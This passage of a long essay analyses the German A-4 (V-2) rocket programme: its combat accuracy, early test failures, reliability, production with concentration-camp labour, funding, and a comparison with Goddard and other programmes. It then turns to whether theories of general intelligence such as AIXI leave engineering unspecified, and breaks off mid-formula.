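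In one of the more accurate periods, from 26 October to 4 November 1944, 44 rockets reached Britain and 33 of them fell in the London region, which suggests a circular error of about 14 km. Four of the others landed more than 40 km from central London. That looks more like equipment failure than ordinary scatter, so the rockets that worked properly were probably somewhat more accurate. Over the whole campaign, the Germans fired at least 1,300 rockets at London, and 518 fell in the region. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 with Meillerwagen* gives an average miss of more than nine miles (14 km), but that figure includes the V-1 flying bomb.

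Several things could have made combat results worse than trials. Many early rockets had been kept in poorly equipped stores, where their delicate instruments corroded. The Germans were also correcting their aim from false reports. British double agents reported real explosions in central London but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short, which made short shots look accurate. This may have helped keep the centre of the impacts in Poplar, about 6 km east of the aiming point, during that same period in the autumn.

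### A target large enough to hit

Colonel Becker, the head of the army's ballistics section, had originally called for "long-range precision rockets", but the A-4 was not accurate enough to meet that description when it was ready for use. The *Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets*, produced by British intelligence in June 1943, identified control in flight as the main problem. According to the report, the engineers would probably prefer to wait until at least 1944, but Hitler wanted the rocket within months, in which case London would be the only worthwhile target. After the war, Hill similarly thought that the Germans might have waited for better accuracy if their situation had been less desperate. In The London Gazette, he blamed the rocket's poor results on both its inaccuracy and the small number fired.

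The engineers had solved part of the guidance problem by 1944. Duncan calls the A-4's system the first practical inertial guidance system and says that no other worked until 1949. It could stop an engine near the right speed without help from the ground, which nobody had done before. But the standard system's error of 5 km was 25 times the 200 metres the team had aimed for in 1939. The army could use the rocket because it chose a target many kilometres wide.

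Between 25 September and 12 October 1944, one German unit fired 44 rockets from Friesland, in the northern Netherlands, all but one apparently at Norwich, a smaller target than London at roughly 6 km across. About 37 reached England or the sea just off its coast. At the accuracy F. K. Mueller gives, adjusted for the longer range, four or five should have hit the city. None did, although Hill noted that these rockets landed closer together than those aimed at London.

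## From one successful flight to a rocket that worked repeatedly

In 1942 more than half of the A-4s exploded or fell within a few kilometres of the launch site. One flew as planned that October, but it took nearly two more years to produce an A-4 that the army could use. The rockets later aimed at Norwich all missed the city, but most reached the English coast.

### The first ten rockets

Schulze lists the first ten A-4s from the Peenemünde documents but leaves the eighth entry blank.

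| Rocket | Date | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 March 1942 | An engine test on the ground destroyed it | Engine or pumps |
| 2 | 13 June 1942 | Rolled through full turns and fell into the sea 1.3 km away | Control |
| 3 | 16 August 1942 | Lost electrical power after 4 seconds, left its path after 20 and fell 8.7 km away | Electrical supply |
| 4 | 3 October 1942 | Flew 190 km on the planned path | Nothing |
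| 5 | 21 October 1942 | Flew 147 km | Unknown |
| 6 | 9 November 1942 | Climbed straight up to 67 km instead of leaning over | Guidance |
| 7 | 28 November 1942 | Tumbled and lost some metal covers; the engine ran for only 37 seconds | Control, perhaps structure |
| 8 | – | – | – |
| 9 | 12 December 1942 | Exploded after 4 seconds, as it began to lean over | Unknown |
| 10 | 7 January 1943 | Exploded on its launcher during ignition | Ignition |

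The failures had no common cause. Two began in the engine or its feed system, two or three in control and guidance, and one in the electrical supply, so a perfect engine would not have prevented most of them.

Some entries probably leave out a second fault. The engine of the 13 June rocket stopped at about 55 seconds, and the rocket hit the sea 96 seconds after take-off. After a normal burn of that length, it would have coasted for several minutes, so it must have lost thrust or tumbled as well as rolled. The 9 November rocket would have climbed well over 100 km after a full burn straight up, so its engine must also have stopped early.

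On 16 August the engine and pumps kept running for 41 seconds after an electrical fault cut the power, and the rocket passed the speed of sound. It probably left its path because the vane motors had no current.

Four days before the October launch, Dornberger warned Peenemünde that Hitler did not believe in the guidance system and that the army's own weapons chief was beginning to doubt the team's word. Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, quotes the letter and calls the success perfectly timed. (Schulze puts the rocket at a height of 90 km when its engine stopped. That must be the peak of its flight, because even at its top speed of 1,500 m/s from the start it would have covered only 87 km by then.)

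Petersen (2005), in *Engineering Consent*, a history of the Peenemünde workforce, writes that the team achieved this flight with virtually no previous practical knowledge. That undervalues the three years of A-5 launches that preceded the flight. But one flight was weak evidence of how often later A-4s would work. One full success in eight launch attempts is consistent with a true success rate from less than 1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

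Neufeld dismisses the German historian Heinz Dieter Hölsken's claim that the next thirteen rockets all failed, and the flight of 147 km only eighteen days later supports Neufeld. A rocket only about 12 per cent too slow would fall that far short of 190 km, and an engine that stopped three or four seconds early would explain the lower speed.

### Why working parts failed together

The rocket equation gives the speed of a rocket whose parts all work. If the rocket needs n parts, and each works with probability r independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is

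R = rⁿ

If a rocket's cooling, combustion, pumping, structure, control, guidance and electrical supply each work nine times out of ten, the whole rocket works 0.9⁷ of the time, or a little less than half. With 1,000 essential parts, each 99.9 per cent reliable, it works only 37 per cent of the time. For it to work 90 per cent of the time, each part can fail only about once in 10,000 flights. The A-4's injector head alone had about 1,100 parts, although many of them were not essential.

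The formula also holds only if each part works as well in the rocket as it did on the test bench, and in the A-4 many did not. In some A-4s, vibration just after lift-off separated the contacts of a relay, a switch operated by a small electromagnet, and stopped the engine. Shaking a relay by a tenth of a millimetre a hundred times a second accelerates its contacts at up to four times gravity. The engineers had to fit sturdier contacts.

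Pipes caused similar trouble. If a fitter has to bend a pipe slightly to connect it, the metal is under stress before the engine starts, and vibration adds to that stress. A-4s were prone to explode at heights of 1,200 to 1,800 metres, which they reached about 15 to 20 seconds after take-off. Explosions became less likely once the engineers curved the fuel pipes to keep them free of tension.

A small alcohol leak in the A-4 could start a fire if it splashed onto the pipe that carried steam to the turbine at about 400 °C. The engineers whom Gollin interrogated in 1945 said they insulated the pipe partly to prevent such fires.

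An early engine stop also endangered the launch crew. Von Braun told interrogators that faulty electrical connections sometimes shut the engine down too soon, and the rocket fell back on or near the launch site. The warhead did not explode on impact, because its fuse armed only at the end of the planned burn. But the remaining propellants usually caught fire, and the heat was likely to set off the explosive after about half an hour.

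Small variations could also add up without anything breaking. The A-4's thrust depended on the steam for its turbine, and the equipment that fed peroxide to the steam generator under nitrogen pressure varied at several points:

- A valve reduced the nitrogen from 200 atmospheres to about 33. It could hold that pressure to within 0.6 atmospheres, or nearly 2 per cent, but the expanding gas cooled the valve and made it less accurate, so the engineers heated it electrically.
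- The strength of the peroxide varied from one delivery to the next. To keep the steam at the right temperature, crews had to change the amount of water in the permanganate solution.
- Crews poured in the permanganate at about 30 °C, but it could cool to 5 °C if the launch was late. They then had to blow hot air over its tank.

If nine independent errors each change the thrust by 1 per cent, they typically combine to about 3 per cent, the square root of nine. In the worst case they all act in the same direction and add up to 9 per cent. A 3 per cent loss of thrust was enough to make the rocket land about 3 km short.

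The designers could allow for some variation by carrying a reserve. Liquid oxygen boiled away at 2 kg a minute while the rocket stood waiting, and the range tables assumed a wait of half an hour. After that wait, a tank that started full still held about 400 kg more oxygen than was needed to burn the alcohol. If all of this excess was still on board at cut-off, it reduced the range by roughly 30 km.

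### How the engineers found the faults

Peenemünde had eleven test stands. The engineers tested valves and small engines on one, turbopumps on another and full-size engines on a third. From 1942 they could also fire a complete A-4 on Test Stand VII, where a scaffold held it upright under a large weighing machine. The exhaust went into a concrete pit lined with steel pipes. The engineers pumped 500 litres of cooling water a second through these pipes, or about 30 tonnes for a one-minute firing.

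Firing the whole rocket on the ground exposed it to its own vibration, heat and cold while the engineers recorded what happened. But explosions on the test stands held up development in the winter of 1941–42, and Dornberger sent his leading engineers three angry appeals in three months. The stands also could not reproduce the acceleration of flight, the thinning air or the fall back to the ground. The engine ran for only about the first minute of a five-minute flight, and the fault that later broke up so many A-4s appeared in the last few seconds of the flight.

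To study those parts of the flight, the engineers had to launch rockets. They had recovered many of the A-5s by parachute, but an A-4 usually ended up in pieces or at the bottom of the Baltic. They therefore relied on telemetry, instrument readings sent by radio during the flight, as with the metal discs that signalled when they melted.

The engineers also needed many more launches. A fault that affects one flight in ten has a 35 per cent chance of not showing up in ten launches, and it takes 29 launches to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The first ten A-4s took ten months. At that rate, 29 would have taken more than two years, and the engineers would then have needed further launches to test their fix.

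The army fired faster once it moved to Blizna in Poland in late 1943. It launched more than 100 rockets there, including ten in one day. Only 15 per cent of the rockets that launched successfully up to mid-March 1944 reached the target area in satisfactory condition, mainly because so many broke up in the air. The first two rockets the army fired in combat, at Paris on 7 September 1944, crashed soon after launch. About 84 per cent of the rockets it fired from Friesland that autumn reached England or its coastal waters.

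The A-4 clearly improved, but by less than the rise in its success rate from 15 per cent at Blizna to 84 per cent in Friesland suggests. The Blizna figure leaves out rockets that failed at launch and counts those that broke up near the target as failures. The Friesland figure includes launch failures but counts any rocket that reached the English coast as a success, even if it then broke up.

### From prototype to factory

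The army ordered a production plant at Peenemünde in November 1938, nearly four years before an A-4 flew. The plant then competed with the development side for workers. In early 1942 Thiel complained in the margin of a letter that the plant used up people and produced nothing.

Production plans changed repeatedly. After steel cuts in late 1939, the army expected to make 500 rockets a year. In August 1941 Hitler said that a few thousand a year would be pointless and asked for hundreds of thousands. Planners found that making that many would use all of Germany's aircraft-building capacity. They settled on 5,000 a year and, according to Neufeld, did not tell Hitler.

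Hitler's order to mass-produce the A-4 reached Dornberger on 22 December 1942, ten days after one had exploded four seconds into its flight. Schulze's list shows seven launches by then, one of them a full success. Armaments minister Albert Speer expected the final technical data by July 1943. In September 1943 von Braun assured an official commission that development was practically complete, but in mid-1944 the rocket still had no complete parts list.

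A factory needs such a list to know which version of each part to make and which other parts it must fit. The A-4's design was still changing. The engineers removed a small control valve from the main oxygen valve, altered pipes and relays, and later reinforced the front of the shell. Thiel's eighteen-cup injector went into production because the simpler one was not ready.

Manufacturing could also bring back a fault that the engineers had already fixed. The piston of the main oxygen valve slid through packing rings, and synthetic rubber rings lost their springiness in the cold. The engineers found a plastic, Igamit, that stayed springy. The first samples had been extruded, or squeezed through a shaped opening, but the production rings were made from the same material in pressure moulds and were useless.

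Neufeld concludes that the A-4 was not ready for production as a weapon until 1944. He argues that the Peenemünde plant would have turned out defective rockets if it had opened earlier. His case is strong, because most of the roughly 1,900 A-4s made by 15 September 1944 must have left the factory without the reinforced shell, which troops began testing only on 30 August.

Output then ran at 600 to 750 rockets a month. McCutcheon puts the total at 6,084, close to other counts of about 6,000. The Germans fired about 3,170 at targets, including about 1,610 at Antwerp and 1,360 at London. They used others for tests and training, and the Allies captured many of the rest.

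### The prisoners who built the rockets

Nearly all of these rockets came from Mittelwerk, an underground factory near Nordhausen in central Germany. It relied on the forced labour of concentration-camp prisoners, whom the SS held in the Dora-Mittelbau camp complex.

The leaders of the rocket programme had chosen to use such prisoners before production went underground. In April 1943 Arthur Rudolph, one of von Braun's engineers, reported on how the Heinkel aircraft works used them. Speer's committee for the A-4 recommended doing the same, and Neufeld found that Dornberger and the managers of the Peenemünde plant willingly accepted the suggestion. In June a small concentration camp opened in one of the plant's buildings. The British raid that led Hitler to move production into the tunnels came two months later. In an interview with the National WWII Museum, Neufeld attributes the decision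 to the programme's leaders and Speer's ministry together.

Petersen, citing a 1970 study by Manfred Bornemann and Martin Broszat, writes that perhaps as many as 20,000 Dora-Mittelbau prisoners had died by April 1945. The figure includes prisoners whom the SS judged unfit for work and sent to the gas chambers at Auschwitz and Majdanek, prisoners whom guards murdered during the evacuation of the camp, and 1,500 who died when British aircraft bombed Nordhausen on 3 and 4 April 1945.

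V2 Rocket History gives a lower range of 12,000 to 18,000 deaths, but it counts only deaths caused directly by forced labour in the V-weapon plants. Attacks with the A-4 killed an estimated 9,000 people, fewer than even the lowest estimate of deaths in production, although some of the prisoners who died were building the V-1.

### Staff and spending

Von Braun recalled that the early programme's yearly budget at Kummersdorf never exceeded 80,000 marks. In 1936 the air force promised five million marks for a new centre at Peenemünde, and the army promised six million to outdo it.

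| Date | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1930s, Kummersdorf | 78 working on rockets | Up to 80,000 marks a year |
| 1936, start of building at Peenemünde | More than 10,000 construction workers | 11 million marks promised |
| 1937–38, Peenemünde | – | 300 million marks to build the centre |
| October 1939, production plant | 9,000 construction workers requested | – |
| Early 1945, evacuation of Peenemünde | About 4,000 staff | – |
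| Whole programme | – | About 2 billion marks |

These figures count different things, so they cannot show how quickly spending or the number of engineers grew each year. The figure of 300 million marks comes from Gollin's interrogations. It is 27 times what the two services had promised in 1936, so it may include wartime construction. Neufeld's total of 2 billion is the most useful for comparison with other projects.

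That total comes to about 330,000 marks for each of 6,000 rockets. A finished A-4 cost 100,000 marks in January 1944 and 50,000 by March 1945. Forced labour helped keep the price down. At those prices, the 6,000 rockets cost no more than about 600 million marks to build, so most of the money must have gone on development, test stands, factories and launching equipment.

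## Which problem set the delay

The A-4 first flew successfully 39 years after Tsiolkovskiy published his equation, 19 years after Oberth's first book, and a month short of ten years after von Braun began work for the German army. For the first 29 years, the people working on rockets were theorists, amateurs and Goddard. That period is poor evidence of how hard the engineering was, because hardly anyone had the money to attempt a large rocket. In the last ten years, the army funded the work continuously, and its engineers solved every problem that had prevented the A-4 from flying.

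Even Goddard, the one man who was building rockets, did not start work on liquid fuel until about 1921, after about six years on his cartridge rocket. American Heritage's *God Pity A One-Dream Man* (2025), a reissue of an older essay, quotes his notes from 1909, in which he had already proposed jets of hydrogen and oxygen fed from small tanks. Both gases were costly and scarce in liquid form, hydrogen especially.

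The A-4 was hardly late by the army's prewar schedule. According to Neufeld, the army's leaders approved the concept of a rocket with a 270 km range in 1936 and expected it to be ready in 1943. The first successful flight, in October 1942, fits that plan. In September 1939 the army's commander-in-chief moved the date up to September 1941. The rocket missed that deadline by years, but Neufeld thinks the deadline was unrealistic from the start and that Dornberger accepted such dates partly to sell the programme.

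### When work on each problem began

| Problem | Who named it, and when | Serious work for the army | Good enough for the A-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Tsiolkovskiy, 1903 | 1932–34 | Between 1939 and 1941 |
| Combustion | Tsiolkovskiy, by 1927 | 1932, and under Thiel from 1936 | September 1941 |
| Pumping | Goddard, 1914 | Mid-1935 | June 1942 at the latest |
| Light structure | Tsiolkovskiy, by 1926 | 1936 | October 1942 for one flight, August 1944 for service |
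| Stability | Tsiolkovskiy, 1903 | 1932 | October 1939 on the A-5, October 1942 on the A-4 |
| Guidance | Boykow, by 1938 | 1939 | October 1942 for one flight, 1944 for a very large target |
| Repeated operation | – | 1942 | September 1944 |

Most dates in the last column are for a test or flight in which the part worked. Some parts may have been ready months earlier and had to wait for the others.

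For cooling, pumping and stability, the delay before serious work began was much longer than the work itself. Serious work on cooling began with von Braun's test chambers, 29 years after Tsiolkovskiy's first proposal, and took at most nine years. Work on pumping began after a 21-year delay and took at most seven years. Work on stability began after a 29-year delay and took seven years, if the A-5 counts as the solution.

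### The engine, the pumps and the control system

When teams work on several parts side by side, the rocket can fly only when the last part is ready. If the parts are ready at times t₁, t₂ and so on, the earliest possible flight is at

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Project planners call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path. Finishing a task sooner brings the flight forward only if the task is on that path, and only until another chain becomes the longest.

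The engine held up the long-range rocket longer than control did. The A-3 crashes of December 1937 stopped full-scale flights for 22 months, but the A-5 was flying under control in October 1939, when the big engine was still overheating and its pumps were far from ready. Even if all four A-3s had flown perfectly, the team would have had no engine that could lift a 12.5-tonne rocket.

The control engineers were less than three years ahead, however, because the A-5 flew far more slowly than the A-4. They needed to know how the fins would behave at up to five times the speed of sound. Weapons and Warfare's *Sanger Amerika Bomber* describes a wind tunnel at Aachen that reached 3.3 times the speed of sound in 1934, but its test section was only four inches (10 cm) across. Rudolf Hermann, who had worked there, went to Peenemünde in 1937 and built two tunnels with 16-inch sections. These tunnels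 eventually reached 4.4 times the speed of sound, but only after he had spent time developing the right nozzles. Good measurements at the highest speeds therefore probably came after the A-5's first success.

Thiel's group spent five years on the engine, from autumn 1936 until it settled the pattern of spray inserts in September 1941. The pumps took up to seven years, from mid-1935 to June 1942, when an A-4 engine ran for about 55 seconds in flight. Engineers could develop the two separately, since heavy pressurized tanks can feed an engine on a test stand. But the A-4 needed both, so perfecting either one by 1940 would still have left the rocket waiting for the other. Perfect pumps would have saved at most nine months, because the engine was not ready until about September 1941.

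Propulsion as a whole therefore seems most likely to have set the date of the first flight, but neither the engine nor the turbopump clearly did so alone. The engine probably would have if the team had insisted on the single large injector it wanted. Thiel's group instead used eighteen small injectors, which Neufeld calls an interim solution for lack of time. The resulting injector head was awkward to make, but accepting it removed a bottleneck that might have lasted for years.

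The events of 1942 also limit how much time any late improvement could have saved. A ground test destroyed the first complete rocket on 18 March, and the first launch came 87 days later, on 13 June. With a sound engine and pumps in March, launches might have begun up to twelve weeks earlier. The rocket launched on 13 June failed because it rolled. Perfect roll control could have brought the first success forward by at most sixteen weeks, and probably by less, since that rocket seems to have had a second fault.

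The fully inertial guidance system that Steinhoff describes was ready by 1943, after the first flight in October 1942, so it could not have delayed that flight. Structural problems did not delay the first flight either, but they probably delayed the weapon more than anything else did. The first attacks came nearly two years after the flight, and for much of that time A-4s were breaking up as they came down. Neufeld also lists the air raid of August 1943, the move to the underground factory and a shortage of ground equipment among the causes of the delay after the first flight.

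### Seven problems at once

Perhaps no single problem set the date. Suppose that seven teams work on seven problems for ten years, and that each solution is equally likely to arrive at any moment in that period. On average, the last solution arrives after

10 × 7/8 = 8.75 years

and the second-last after 7.5 years. Even an instant answer to the slowest problem would then bring the flight forward by only 15 months. In a real programme the gain would often be smaller, because managers move people to whatever is running late. Peenemünde did this with its unfinished factory, whose construction workers it repeatedly sent to more urgent jobs on the development side.

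This explanation fits the first ten A-4s, which failed in several different ways. It also shows why the number of teams matters. If each of seven problems takes a team two years, one team solving them in turn needs fourteen years, while seven teams working in parallel need two.

### Money and priority

In his memoirs, Dornberger blamed Hitler's scepticism for much of the delay. Neufeld checked that claim against the programme's papers and rejected it. In November 1939 Hitler cut Peenemünde's monthly steel allowance for 1940 from 6,000 tons to 2,000, but he ordered development to continue. The cut mainly harmed the production plant.

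Neufeld found three occasions, all in 1940, when the struggle for priority seriously disrupted contracts for important components, especially gyroscopes and transmitters. Yet Steinhoff, who ran guidance and control, reported that his division had met its goals in almost every area that year. Although a division head has reasons to report success, Steinhoff also had the most cause to complain, because the disruption had hit his division hardest. Neufeld concludes that the priority battle delayed the work by a few months at most. He allows a few more months because many other weapons shared the top priority, and attributes the long delays to the difficulty of the technology.

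His argument is convincing for the years after 1939, when the programme was large, but it does not show that money was unimportant earlier. The army approached a pump maker only in 1935, Thiel took over the engine in 1936 and Hermann arrived in 1937. If the army had started this work in 1932, it might have gained two or three years. But von Braun was then a twenty-year-old student who had not yet built a working engine for the army, so he could hardly have told a pump maker what to build.

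Funding was also partly a result of technical success. According to an essay on the website Weapons and Warfare, the programme could not have grown without the team's real achievements, and the money those achievements attracted made further ones possible.

### An army that wanted a long-range rocket

The theorists wanted to explore space, and nobody was prepared to pay for that on the scale required. In his introduction, Winter credits the rocket societies of the 1920s and 1930s with engines, test stands and experience of handling liquid oxygen, but a foreword to his book describes their lack of funds as depressing. When von Braun moved from the Berlin society to the army, he kept the same basic technology but now had a customer for it.

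That customer was largely Karl Becker, whose ballistics section began investigating powder rockets in 1929–30 and liquid fuels soon afterwards. Becker had worked on the Paris Gun, which fired about 320 shells into Paris from 125 km away in 1918. The A-4's specification called for twice that gun's range and a hundred times its payload. According to the Weapons and Warfare essay, the programme could hardly have started in the early 1930s without Becker, and would not have grown so large so early without the Nazi regime's reckless rearmament.

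Becker's hope of outranging guns is enough to explain why the army turned to rockets. Many accounts instead credit the Treaty of Versailles, which restricted German artillery but did not mention rockets. In an interview for the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld calls this a myth and says the omission was unimportant.

Some of the demand rested on a mistaken belief that other countries were developing long-range rockets too, which Dornberger had told his superiors. In 1940 he pointed out that news of Goddard had stopped in 1938, supposedly because the US War Department had stepped in. Goddard was in fact still working in New Mexico with a few assistants and private money, and the United States had no long-range rocket programme.

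According to the Weapons and Warfare essay, Hölsken thinks the A-4 came too early because the electronics of the time could not make it accurate enough to be worth its cost. Neufeld agrees that it came too early and estimates that it brought forward the intercontinental missile and the space launcher by as much as a decade. If they are right, a government that had weighed the cost sensibly would have built such a rocket later, so the army's poor judgement shortened the delay.

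### What other industries supplied

According to the foreword to Winter's book, the British rocket engineer A. V. Cleaver said that by 1900 people knew about 90 per cent of the science needed to go to the Moon but still lacked the engineering and technology. In the 1920s, the aircraft industry supplied some of what was missing, including better alloys, aerodynamics and light structures.

Liquid oxygen was scarce. Invention & Technology's *The Rocket Man* says Goddard got too little from Linde Air Products, which made it as a by-product of its welding business. Smithsonian magazine's *Robert Goddard Was All Business in Launching His Rocket Career* describes how he carried it in a 32-ounce vacuum flask, wrapped in wool and felt on a wooden tray. The flask held a little over a kilogram of liquid oxygen, so filling one A-4 would have taken about 4,500 flasks.

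A small rocket needed only a few flasks of liquid oxygen. The vacuum flask dated from 1892, and the gasoline, tubing and thin sheet metal in Goddard's 1926 rocket were ordinary materials. Someone with his knowledge could probably have flown a similar rocket ten or fifteen years earlier, so the limits of industry do not explain why nobody did.

The A-4 depended more on recent industry, but it needed some recent products more than others. Its light-alloy tanks weighed about 200 kg. Steel tanks of the same thickness would have weighed nearly 600 kg and shortened the range by 30 to 40 km, making the rocket worse but not impossible. Ordinary steel also turns brittle at the temperature of liquid oxygen, so the oxygen tank would have needed a special steel or copper. The A-4 also used gyroscopes and vane motors from aircraft, and Walter's peroxide steam plant, which dated from the 1930s. Peroxide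 was convenient but not essential, since Goddard drove his pumps with warm oxygen.

Supersonic wind tunnels were harder to replace. The one at Aachen opened only two years before the army specified the A-4, and it could only test models small enough to fit in a space about as wide as a hand. An army that had started in 1922 would probably have needed to build its own tunnels or learn how to design the fins from failed test flights.

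### Goddard's record

Goddard is the best comparison because he worked on most of the same problems at the same time. American Heritage puts his total funding at $209,940 over 24 years, more than any other American scientist received for a single project before the Second World War. He ran 103 ground tests and attempted 48 flights, of which 38 left the ground, including all of the last 26 attempts.

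Goddard built most of the types of component used in the A-4, including film-cooled engines, centrifugal pumps, turbines, gyroscopes and jet vanes. According to a NASA list by Graham, he also flew a rocket in 1937 that steered by swivelling its whole engine under gyroscope control, which the A-4 could not do. Yet his highest flight, in March 1937, reached only about 9,000 feet (2.7 km). His strongest engine produced 985 pounds of thrust (447 kg) in January 1941, according to Air & Space Magazine. The A-4's engine produced 56 times as much thrust.

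Von Braun later wrote that Goddard was "ahead of us all" until 1936. That is generous about height, since the A-2s climbed about 2 km or more in December 1934, when Goddard's best was 2,000 feet (600 metres). But the A-2 could not steer, while Goddard had flown jet vanes in 1932. He stayed ahead in steering for some time after 1936, since the army's first rockets with vanes crashed in December 1937.

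### Why Goddard fell behind

The German programme eventually spent about 2 billion marks, or $800 million at the official exchange rate of about 2.5 marks to the dollar. This was nearly 4,000 times what Goddard received, but most of the money came after German rockets had flown higher than his. The early budget at Kummersdorf never exceeded 80,000 marks (about $32,000) a year. From 1930 Goddard received $25,000 a year from the philanthropist Daniel Guggenheim, although the Depression interrupted this funding between 1932 and 1934.

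The 80,000 marks budgeted for Kummersdorf and Goddard's grant did not cover the same costs. The German budget comes to about 1,000 marks for each of the 78 people there, too little even to pay their wages, so the army must have met other costs separately. Goddard had to pay himself, his assistants and his suppliers from his grant. The Germans therefore had more staff and could divide the problems among them.

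American Heritage fairly argues in Goddard's defense that he needed far more money than any private foundation could afford, and that he was tackling a dozen problems at once. It also notes that the United States had no use for a long-range rocket during the war, a point Goddard himself made in a 1944 memorandum. But he had been more optimistic at the start, when he told Charles Lindbergh, the aviator who found him his patron, that $25,000 a year might let him do in four years what would otherwise take a lifetime.

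*The Legacies Of Robert H. Goddard And Hermann J. Oberth* (Hunley, 1996) credits both men with contributions to Western rocketry. But Hunley, quoted in *Invention & Technology*, and Clark University both blame Goddard's slow progress on working alone and changing several parts between tests. For example, after a rocket crashed in 1931, Goddard changed the fuel flow, the chamber, the parachute release, the cooling, the gasoline tank and the rocket's length before the next test.

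Launius and Coopersmith instead praise Goddard for systematic experiments. Their evidence comes mainly from his early calculations and laboratory work, and Hunley's from his later flights, so both descriptions can be right. The small scale of Goddard's work also partly explains the habit Hunley criticizes. Testing those six changes one at a time would have taken six flights, or about two years at Goddard's average of about three attempts a year, while the Germans launched about two A-5s a month.

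Another reason is Goddard's choice of problem. Lindbergh thought that Goddard underrated the importance of actual flights. From 1938 Goddard concentrated on pumps, which his rockets hardly needed. The rockets carried about 115 kg of propellant and weighed about 100 kg empty. By the formula for pressurized tanks, tanks strong enough for 20 bar, together with their nitrogen and its bottles, would have weighed about 25 kg. Even if the pumps and light tanks had weighed nothing, they would have raised the ideal speed only from about 810 to 950 m/s. Raising the exhaust velocity from the 1,240 m/s he achieved to the A-4's 2,000 m/s would have increased the ideal speed by 60 per cent.

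The German A-5 confirms this. It used nitrogen pressure instead of pumps and climbed to 7.5 miles (12 km), more than four times Goddard's record. Pumps became necessary at the size of the A-4, but Goddard never built a rocket close to that size. Better combustion would have improved his small rockets more than the pumps he developed.

Goddard's secrecy kept others from helping him. In 1922 he was unnerved when Oberth asked him to share his research. In 1938 Harry Guggenheim, Daniel's son, urged him to work with the rocket group at the California Institute of Technology, and Goddard replied that cooperation would take too much time and money. He was already reserved, and Launius and Coopersmith point out that newspaper ridicule after 1920 made him more guarded, so his isolation was not entirely his own doing.

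Goddard's secrecy also forced others to repeat his work. Gizmodo's *How Robert Goddard Almost Killed Space Flight* even blames it for delaying Europe's first liquid-fuel rocket until 1931. After a test flight in April 1932, Goddard felt the four vanes in the wreckage. The one that should have moved into the exhaust was warm and the others were cold, so he concluded that the system worked but needed larger vanes. The German A-3's vanes were probably also too weak, and a published report might have warned its designers. But the warning would hardly have sped up the A-4, because the engine and pumps were not ready.

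Neufeld and Winter both conclude that Goddard had essentially no technical influence on the German army's rockets. Aerospace America's *Goddard and the 1920s space craze* claims that his work inspired Oberth and von Braun, but Oberth learned of it only as his own book was going to print, so it cannot have been his starting point. American engineers lost some time after the war because they did not know Goddard's work. The encyclopedia article *Robert H. Goddard* reports that the rocket engineer Sutton and his colleagues had never heard of him in the late 1940s, and that Sutton thought the details would have saved them effort.

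### Soviet and American rockets

The Soviet Union had state support and several capable groups. They flew a rocket on alcohol and liquid oxygen, as the Germans did. Winter thinks their R-06 of 1939 may have been the first scientific rocket designed using a wind tunnel. But the leaders of the main laboratories faced execution or labour camps in Stalin's purges of 1936–38. Sergei Korolev, who later led Soviet space rocketry, spent months in the Kolyma gold mines. War on the Rocks describes the Soviet programme as stagnating while the German one advanced rapidly.

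The Soviet groups also had different aims. Dushkin (1977), in *Experimental research and design planning in the field of liquid-propellant rocket engines*, lists engines from 1934 to 1944 for winged and wingless rockets, rocket gliders and aircraft. Even without the purges, the groups might not have built anything like an A-4.

Soviet engineers who studied the A-4 in Germany after the war worried about its control and guidance as well as its engine. Chertok, one of them, recalls a colleague saying in an argument around the beginning of 1946 that they still did not know how to make the instruments, or how to control the flight once they had them. Control and guidance might have been the bottleneck for engineers who could copy a working German engine.

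In the United States, progress sped up when military contracts arrived. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Early U.S. Rocketry* describes how Wyld and three other members of the American Rocket Society founded Reaction Motors with $5,000. Under a Navy contract from 1942, the company scaled Wyld's engine up from 90 pounds of thrust to 1,000 and then 3,000, and by 1945 it still employed only 35 people.

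The group at the California Institute of Technology began its rocket research in 1936 and also expanded with military funding. The army wanted a missile with a range of 60 miles, called the Corporal. Frank Malina, who had started the research, thought this was too big a step and proposed building a smaller rocket first, much as von Braun's team had turned to the A-5. The smaller rocket, the WAC Corporal, climbed 44 miles (71 km) on its first try in October 1945, about nine years after the group began. Its designers had far less money than Peenemünde, but their rocket was much smaller, and by then they knew that a large one could work.

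### How far one success can support a cause

Only one programme built a long-range rocket before 1945. It had a military customer, generous funding, a large staff, a strong industrial base and a talented leader, and it tested often. Goddard lacked a military customer, generous funding and a large staff, and he seldom tested. Because these differences occurred together, comparing the two programmes cannot show how much each one mattered. The Soviet case has the same problem, since the purges and the programme's different aims could each help explain why it did not produce a long-range rocket.

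Dates within the German programme are better evidence, because they compare stages of the same programme. Perfect control probably would not have brought the first flight forward by years, since the A-5 was under control while the engine and pumps were still unfinished. The dates also show that once complete rockets existed, the first success could have come only a few months earlier. No army began work in 1922, so the evidence for what one would have achieved by starting then is much weaker.

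Later rockets cannot show which problem set the delay. After the war the United States, the Soviet Union and France all brought in German engineers and used A-4 technology, so none of them had to solve the seven problems from the beginning.

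## Whether theories of general intelligence leave similar engineering unspecified

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, rather than one kind, such as playing chess. There is no agreed test for it, so forecasters often choose a narrower milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

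A comparison with the A-4 requires a theory of intelligence that corresponds to the rocket equation. The two best candidates are AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, and the scaling laws of deep learning, which engineers found by measurement.

### AIXI and universal intelligence

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 and developed it in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). In each turn, the agent chooses an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible by some final turn.

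AIXI starts with no information about how its environment works. It gives a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)) to every computer program q that would have produced the observations and rewards so far, given AIXI's actions, where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Simpler explanations therefore count for more, but any complicated explanation that fits keeps some weight.

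A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. AIXI follows the policy

π* = argmax over π of Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(π, q)

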